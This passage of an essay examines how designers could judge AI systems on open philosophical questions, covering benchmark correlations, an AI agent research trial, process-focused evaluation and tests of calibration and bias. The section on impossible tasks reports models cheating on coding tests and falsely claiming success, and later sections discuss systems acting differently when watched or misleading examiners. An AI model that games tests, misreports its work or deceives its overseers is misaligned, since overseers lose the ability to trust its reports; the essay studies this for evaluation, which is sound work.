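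Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines results from 39 benchmarks into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places the abilities of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a principal component analysis of benchmark scores. The first component, the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, accounted for about half of that variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. A much weaker second component distinguished models that were good at carrying out tasks with tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

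Epoch gives two explanations for a general component, so finding one may not support *G*. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds, so they provide little evidence for one over the other. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

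In the deep world, progress on checkable questions might also improve a system's answers to philosophical questions, such as those about insects. In the contingent world, developers would have to train for that improvement separately, which they can't do directly without a way to score the answers.

Correlations can also arise because models improve over time, just as taller children tend to know more words because they are usually older. Epoch gives a similar warning about benchmarks that include models from many years. One set of results runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

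Even if two checkable tests measured closely related abilities, their correlation would say little about a third ability that nobody has measured. Suppose that scores in mathematics and code have a correlation of 0.73, and that accuracy on open philosophical questions has a correlation of *ρ* with mathematics. Its correlation with code must then lie in the range

0.73*ρ* ± √((1 − 0.73²)(1 − *ρ*²)).

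If *ρ* were 0.5, the correlation between philosophy and code could range from about −0.23 to 0.96. Nobody knows *ρ*, because measuring it would require scores on the open questions.

A high correlation between models' scores in mathematics and philosophy wouldn't show how often they were right about philosophy. If three models scored 70, 80 and 90 per cent in mathematics, and were right about 41, 42 and 43 per cent of open philosophical questions, the correlation would be perfect, but even the best model would be wrong about most of the philosophical questions.

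Researchers also disagree about whether there is only one general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found one. It attributes the conflict partly to test sets that cover too few abilities. Epoch proposes checking whether results on an unusual test that models haven't been trained for fit the general pattern, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't easily tell which tests would be unusual.

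### Engineering without research judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents did the easily checked parts of research much better than the parts that require judgement. They gave the central question of each of two machine-learning papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate computing budget. The papers' original authors then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

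The agents did all the research engineering themselves, except for fixing one bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers did. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. But the original authors rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, much like those the authors first tried, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. One agent, looking for a way to detect changes in a model's data, abandoned six approaches in fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such method existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this step "a huge leap". A philosopher who tried six definitions of knowledge and concluded that knowledge can't be defined would make the same mistake.

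The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later. One reviewer pointed out that failures with six hand-designed statistics didn't rule out a better one. But the serious objections came alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. They mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Philosophers also have to judge how much an objection matters, and a system that can list every standard objection to a theory may still be poor at judging this.

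Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail. An agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The conference, NeurIPS, also rejects most papers that people submit, and the reviewers knew an AI had written these two and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although that agent found more realistic data. They plan further tests with newer models.

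The pattern of failure is more informative than the number of rejections. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but they didn't. Even people who study AI agents couldn't easily predict whether success at one part of the job would come with success at another. A designer who watched a system formalise arguments and find obscure references would have similar difficulty predicting whether it could tell a good premise from a bad one.

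Human judgement is an imperfect check on such work. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, and that the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. If every paper has a correct verdict, the committees' average error rate was at least half of that, or about one in eight. The original authors know their questions much better than most reviewers, but the designer of a philosophical AI system can't assume that her experts are more consistent than these committees.

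### Tasks that nobody could complete

Bowkis and colleagues cite two other figures, which they trace to system cards, the reports that companies publish about the abilities and risks of new models. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 on impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety group, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples. OpenAI includes this result in its system card, in a section on whether the model deliberately underperforms.

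These figures show what the models do when they can't succeed honestly, not how often they cheat in ordinary work, because the testers chose tasks on which honest success was impossible. On a solvable task, a model that is trying to solve the problem and one that is only trying to pass the test may produce the same program, but on an impossible task they behave differently. The same difference could matter in philosophy, where the honest answer is sometimes that the known arguments don't settle the question. A system that had learned to produce whatever passes might offer a confident proof instead.

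Opus 4.7's two predecessors had also cheated 45 per cent of the time by default, so the models had become better at coding without becoming more honest on these tasks. But when Anthropic instructed Opus 4.7 not to cheat, the rate fell to 12.5 per cent. Anthropic could tell that the instruction worked because it could recognise cheating, which would be harder to do in an essay on ethics.

Impossible tasks let a designer recognise a false claim of success without knowing how to do the task. She could ask a system for a valid argument from premises that don't support the conclusion, or for the page on which Kant makes a claim that he never made. This would test whether the system is honest about its failures on philosophical material, but not whether its moral views are true. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* discusses, a system that can tell when someone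 is checking its work may behave differently when nobody is.

### The experiment still missing

A more direct test of transfer would use hard questions that people have settled since a model's training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such experiments, which they list as work still to be done, and suggest using weaker models with earlier training cutoffs, because people have settled more questions since those cutoffs.

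1. Researchers choose a model whose training data end on a known date.
2. They train copies of it on different proxies, such as mathematics, code and forecasting, and leave one copy as it was.
3. They ask every copy about disputes that were open on that date, withholding the answers and all later evidence.
4. They mark the replies against what people now know, and see which proxies helped.

They could then compare the improvement on the withheld questions with the improvement on the proxy:

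transfer ratio = gain on withheld questions / gain on proxy questions.

If training raised a copy's score in mathematics from 70 to 90 per cent and its score on the withheld questions from 50 to 55, the ratio would be 5/20, or 0.25. A negative ratio would mean the training had made the copy worse at the withheld questions.

The most useful questions would be ones on which most experts were wrong. In 1950, for instance, most geologists rejected the theory that continents move. A model that had learned to predict expert opinion would reject it too, but one that weighed the evidence better might not. The researchers would also have to include disputes in which the majority was right, so that a model couldn't succeed just by contradicting the experts.

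The researchers would need about 390 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance, assuming that the two copies made their mistakes independently. Philosophy has far fewer settled disputes than that, so most of the questions would have to come from science, medicine and history. The researchers would also know the answers when they wrote the questions, and might give them away through the wording or the choice of evidence.

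A further difficulty is that the experiment could include only disputes that people managed to settle. After studying the sea floor, for example, geologists came to accept that continents move. A model that did well on the withheld questions might therefore have learned only to predict what later observations would show, and nobody knows what observation would settle whether insects have moral standing.

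## Judging the reasoning as well as the answers

A designer who can't score a system's answers to open questions can still examine how the system produces them. Reliabilism gives her a reason to do so, since on that view a belief's justification depends on the process that produced it.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. Someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook can try to follow its claims, or can look into its authors' reputations and its peer review. For an AI system, the process includes the model and how its developers trained it. The arguments in a system's essay are part of the output, even if they look like a record of its thinking, because the system may have reached its conclusion in some other way.

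Most judgements combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. Suppose an honest man would tell a story this good half the time, and an ordinary liar one time in twenty. Hearing it should then multiply the detective's odds that Bob is honest by ten. But if Bob were a superintelligence that would invent a story this good whenever it lied, hearing it should halve those odds. A polished essay on the moral standing of insects is likewise weaker evidence if its author could have written an equally polished one for the opposite conclusion.

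### Reading the argument

Carlsmith calls research conceptual if neither experiments nor formal proofs help much in evaluating it, so that people have to rely on thinking and arguing. Philosophy is one of his main examples, and he thinks humans have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work. He adds that people reading a colleague's research usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. They may have less evidence of this for an AI system, which could have learned to exploit their biases, so they have to rely more on the text.

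Readers can often judge an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true. For instance, they may see that an objection to utilitarianism attacks something utilitarians don't believe. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) use this fact to test AI models in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They collected 560 texts defending positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, along with 1,461 arguments against them. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments using a detailed rubric, and other researchers independently rated some of them. A model does well if its ratings match the human ones.

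This test makes up 60 per cent of their index. Another 20 per cent comes from consistency checks, such as whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20 per cent comes from questions in decision theory that have correct answers. Human ratings vary, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on the first test. The highest score they expect on the whole index is therefore

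0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 the best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

The raters agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the models, which suggests that experts can judge arguments fairly consistently, though part of the agreement may come from using the same rubric. A model that agreed with the raters as much as they agreed with one another would have shown that it judges arguments as they do, including overrating any kind of argument that they overrate. Such a model would still be more useful to a designer than one that has learned experts' conclusions, because people who disagree about a conclusion may agree that a particular argument for it is bad.

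### Splitting the argument

People may be able to judge a hard argument more easily in pieces. Here is one about insects:

1. Some insects tend their injuries.
2. An animal that tends its injuries feels pain.
3. Any creature that feels pain has moral standing.
4. Therefore some insects have moral standing.

Biologists can check the first premise, and a logician can confirm that the conclusion follows. The other two premises still require philosophical judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same difficulty in AI safety research. They point out that current methods for splitting up tasks assume that one person can judge each part correctly, but experts will probably keep disagreeing about some parts. They think splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they regard how often that is true as an open question.

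The parts may have to be much easier. Suppose the argument about insects is sound, and a reader accepts it only if she accepts all three premises and the inference. She judges the inference correctly 99 per cent of the time, the first premise 95 per cent, and each disputed premise 70 per cent. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she accepts the argument is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.46.

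A reader who could recognise a sound argument as a whole 60 per cent of the time would do better not to split it into parts and judge each one. If she were right about each disputed premise 90 per cent of the time, her chance of recognising a sound argument by splitting it would rise to 76 per cent. Splitting is better at catching bad arguments. With the original figures, if only the third premise were false, she would mistakenly accept the argument about 20 per cent of the time.

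But her mistakes may not be independent, since someone who finds insects repulsive may misjudge both disputed premises. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a separate problem for methods that split up tasks, because people have to put the parts back together. They imagine ten papers that all support the safety of a new AI system but share an assumption. Ten arguments for the moral standing of insects might all assume that animals that behave alike feel alike. If each argument had a 30 per cent chance of failing and they failed independently, the chance that all ten failed would be about six in a million. If they failed only when the shared assumption was false, and then all failed together, the chance would be 30 per cent.

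Developers could also have two AI systems debate a conclusion in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts this would always be enough. He thinks a huge team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could divide up the task and listen to AI systems debate it. In philosophy, a debate might at least reduce a long essay to one disputed premise. The judge would still have to decide whether that premise was true, but a hospital ethics board would know which premise its decision depended on.

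### Reports that nothing is missing

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that when an AI system says a paper lacks an important idea and names it, a reader can usually check whether the idea matters, but when the system says the paper looks good, the reader can't confirm that nothing is missing. The commenter had already run into this problem with language models, which sometimes failed to mention a serious confusion in a theory they were shown.

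A system can be useful as a critic of philosophy before anyone knows how reliable it is, because readers can judge a counterexample to a theory of knowledge on its merits, whoever suggested it. But when the system reports no flaws, readers have to rely on its ability to find them. A system asked in 1960 to review the theory that knowledge is justified true belief might have reported no problems, and few philosophers could have contradicted it.

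A designer can estimate how much a clean report is worth by giving the system arguments with known flaws. Suppose that half of all arguments have a serious flaw, and that the system finds 90 per cent of these flaws and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound arguments. After a clean report, the chance that the argument is flawed is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10.

If the system found only 40 per cent of the flaws, the chance would be 0.40, hardly better than before the report. The designer can measure the detection rate only for flaws that somebody has already found. The system may be much worse at finding flaws that philosophers have overlooked for decades, and a clean report would be most valuable for those flaws.

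Carlsmith replied that, as long as a system isn't deliberately withholding ideas, the problem resembles getting good suggestions from AI in other fields, such as a new network design that makes training more efficient. The comparison is more useful for finding new ideas than for certifying an argument. A more efficient design is still an improvement if the system missed a better one, but one missed flaw can make an argument worthless.

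### Generalisation and internals

In process-focused evaluation, people try to predict how a system will behave where they can't judge its work well. Carlsmith describes a method that uses physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can evaluate only the first two levels. Developers train a system on the first level and see whether its skill carries over to the second. If it does, they have some evidence that it will carry over to the third.

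A designer could try this with philosophy, using validity as the first level, settled disputes as the second and open questions as the third. But as another commenter on the essay noted, a system that had learned what looks good to people instead of what is good might fail only on the third level, even if it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

Looking inside the network might help to tell these cases apart. Carlsmith suggests that with good enough tools, people could find out what a system is trying to do, which could give them strong evidence that it is trying its hardest even if they can't evaluate its work. Weaker tools might still rule out some kinds of deception. But sincere effort isn't enough in philosophy. Kant and Bentham were presumably both trying their hardest, and if ethics has right answers, at least one of them was badly wrong about it. A designer would learn more if inspection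 revealed a particular distortion, for example that a system's verdict on insects depended on a feature representing what the user wanted to hear.

Carlsmith thinks process-focused methods become more important as people become less able to judge outputs. These methods are also vulnerable to a system that deliberately misleads its examiners, since it could behave well in every experiment on generalisation and perhaps manipulate its own internal states.

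### Tests of reasoning habits

Developers might also reward or test good habits of reasoning directly. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* favours training on process, partly because systems trained on outcomes may game the measures. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes public tests of habits that it calls epistemic virtues. The table lists the main ones and what a tester would need to score them.

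| Habit | Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| no bias towards its maker | swap the organisation or ideology in otherwise identical cases | matched cases |
| no flattery | change the opinion that the user seems to hold | matched cases |
| calibration | compare stated probabilities with the truth | correct answers |
| clarity | penalise hedging that hides what the answer commits to | a judge of hedging |
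| thoroughness | see whether the coverage and detail suit the task | a judge of coverage |
| precision | check every claim a careful reader could find in the answer | reliable sources |

The first two work well on open questions because they need no answer key. A designer could ask whether it is wrong for a company to farm insects, naming the system's developer in one version and a rival in the other. If the system approved of the developer's farm in 70 cases out of 100 and the rival's in 50, she would find a bias of 20 percentage points without having to decide whether farming insects is wrong. Like other consistency tests, this one can only provide evidence against a system's reliability.

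Calibration is the most exact of these habits and the hardest to test in philosophy. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. Forethought suggests using a proper scoring rule, under which a system gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really assigns. In one such rule, the penalty for a stated probability *p* is

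(*p* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who thinks a claim 70 per cent likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. For the claim that insects have moral standing, nobody can fill in *x* without first answering the question.

A test of clarity could do harm if the judge treated every hedge as evasion, because a system that was honestly undecided about insects would learn to sound sure. Forethought recommends varying the tests so that developers don't just train for the scores, and argues that a test can be useful even if it doesn't fully measure what it is meant to. The second point seems right for bias and flattery, where even a crude test can expose a bad system.

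Someone also has to decide which habits count as virtues. Calibration has an independent justification, since anyone who acts on probabilities does better if those probabilities are accurate. A rule about how much weight to give moral intuitions is harder to justify in a similar way.

### The exchange on independent plausibility

Readers discussed this difficulty in the comments on Bentham's Bulldog's essay at Forethought. He had defended Shulman's plan but admitted that open questions might call for different reasoning rules. A commenter replied that if people know of relevant differences between the two kinds of question, they should adjust for them by careful reasoning, not just extrapolate from the scores.

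Bentham's Bulldog suggested also requiring systems to get the right answers on questions where nobody can verify the answer but we are confident which view is right. The commenter thought this an improvement but wanted more, because "epistemology is about more than extrapolating from labeled examples." People can also ask whether a system's basic norms of reasoning are plausible in themselves, and what makes a norm plausible. The commenter granted that a plausible norm could count as another "right answer", but said this seemed to avoid the question of how to decide which answers to label right.

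The two suggestions can conflict. Someone might admire the rigor of a norm of ignoring all intuitions about particular cases, until she noticed that it led to a conclusion she was sure was false. She would then have to give up either the norm or her belief that the conclusion is false, and neither suggestion gives her a way to decide which.

Another commenter denied that progress on unverifiable questions comes mainly from reasoning without evidence. People are confident that stars go on existing after they pass out of the observable universe, because well-tested physics implies that the edge of what we can observe is nothing special. The commenter said that ethics is no different. The example is convincing in physics because a detailed theory explains why the boundary doesn't matter, but ethics has no comparably well-supported theory that connects observations of insects to conclusions about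 their moral standing.

### Does the criterion come back?

Starting from confident cases is particularism again, and starting from plausible norms is close to methodism. Both may therefore seem to bring back the criterion that reliabilism was supposed to do without. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. The designer uses the norms or the cases to decide which system to trust on open questions.
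2. Anything she uses in this way is a criterion, or depends on one.
3. She may use a criterion only if she has first justified it.

The first premise is true by description. The second is plausible for norms, which are general rules, but less obvious for a list of cases. Still, the designer must have chosen the list somehow, perhaps by the rule that we should trust whatever we feel sure of. That rule is general, and it has a poor record, since many defenders of slavery felt sure of their views.

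The third premise is the priority premise applied to standards, and reliabilists reject it. Without it, a critic can still make the weaker claim that the designer's only evidence for her standard is more judgements of the same kind. This wouldn't show that she is unjustified, but she would have little to say to a regulator who found different norms plausible. The weaker claim needs its own premise, that only philosophical judgement can test philosophical judgement. That is partly false, because people can find contradictions, factual errors and bias towards a system's maker without settling any open question.

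The case for a partial, revisable standard starts from reflective equilibrium, a method many philosophers already use. As Carlsmith describes it, they give intuitions only finite weight and also consider how simple and appealing the general principles are. Cases and norms can correct each other, so neither comes first. Someone who thinks this method is enough must reject the priority premise. She must also assume that her starting judgements are right more often than not and that a system's mistakes are largely independent of hers.

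Some arithmetic shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose a designer marks yes-or-no questions with an answer key that is right with probability *k*, and a system is right with probability *r*. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they agree is

*kr* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *r*).

With a key that is 90 per cent accurate, a system that is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with it on 82 per cent of questions, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time on 58 per cent. So an imperfect key can still identify the better system. In general, the difference between two systems' expected scores is

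(2*k* − 1)(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

which favours the more accurate system whenever *k* is above a half. The designer doesn't need to know *k* exactly or have a theory of what makes the answers right. But if *k* is exactly a half, the key tells her nothing, and if it is lower, it favours the worse system.

It matters just as much that the system's answers are independent of the designer's opinions. A system that had learned to repeat her opinions would match her whole answer key, while a system that was always right would disagree with the 10 per cent of the key that was wrong, so she would choose the first. To prevent this, she could keep the cases she is confident about out of the training data and test the system on some cases whose right answers people recognised only after changing their minds. She could also revise the key when a system gave her a good argument against it, though a persuasive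 system might then lead her to abandon correct answers.

A partial standard is therefore enough to reject many bad systems, because nearly everyone accepts the norms this requires. A Kantian and a utilitarian, for example, can agree that a verdict shouldn't change when someone swaps the names of two companies. A partial standard helps much less in choosing between systems that weigh simplicity and intuitions about cases differently. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh these, so the designer has little reason to think her own judgments on this question are right more often than not.

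Her position would be better if the right answers in ethics depended partly on what people would endorse on reflection, as Carlsmith thinks possible. But two designers could still start from the same confident cases, revise them with equal care, and end up with standards that conflict on insects.
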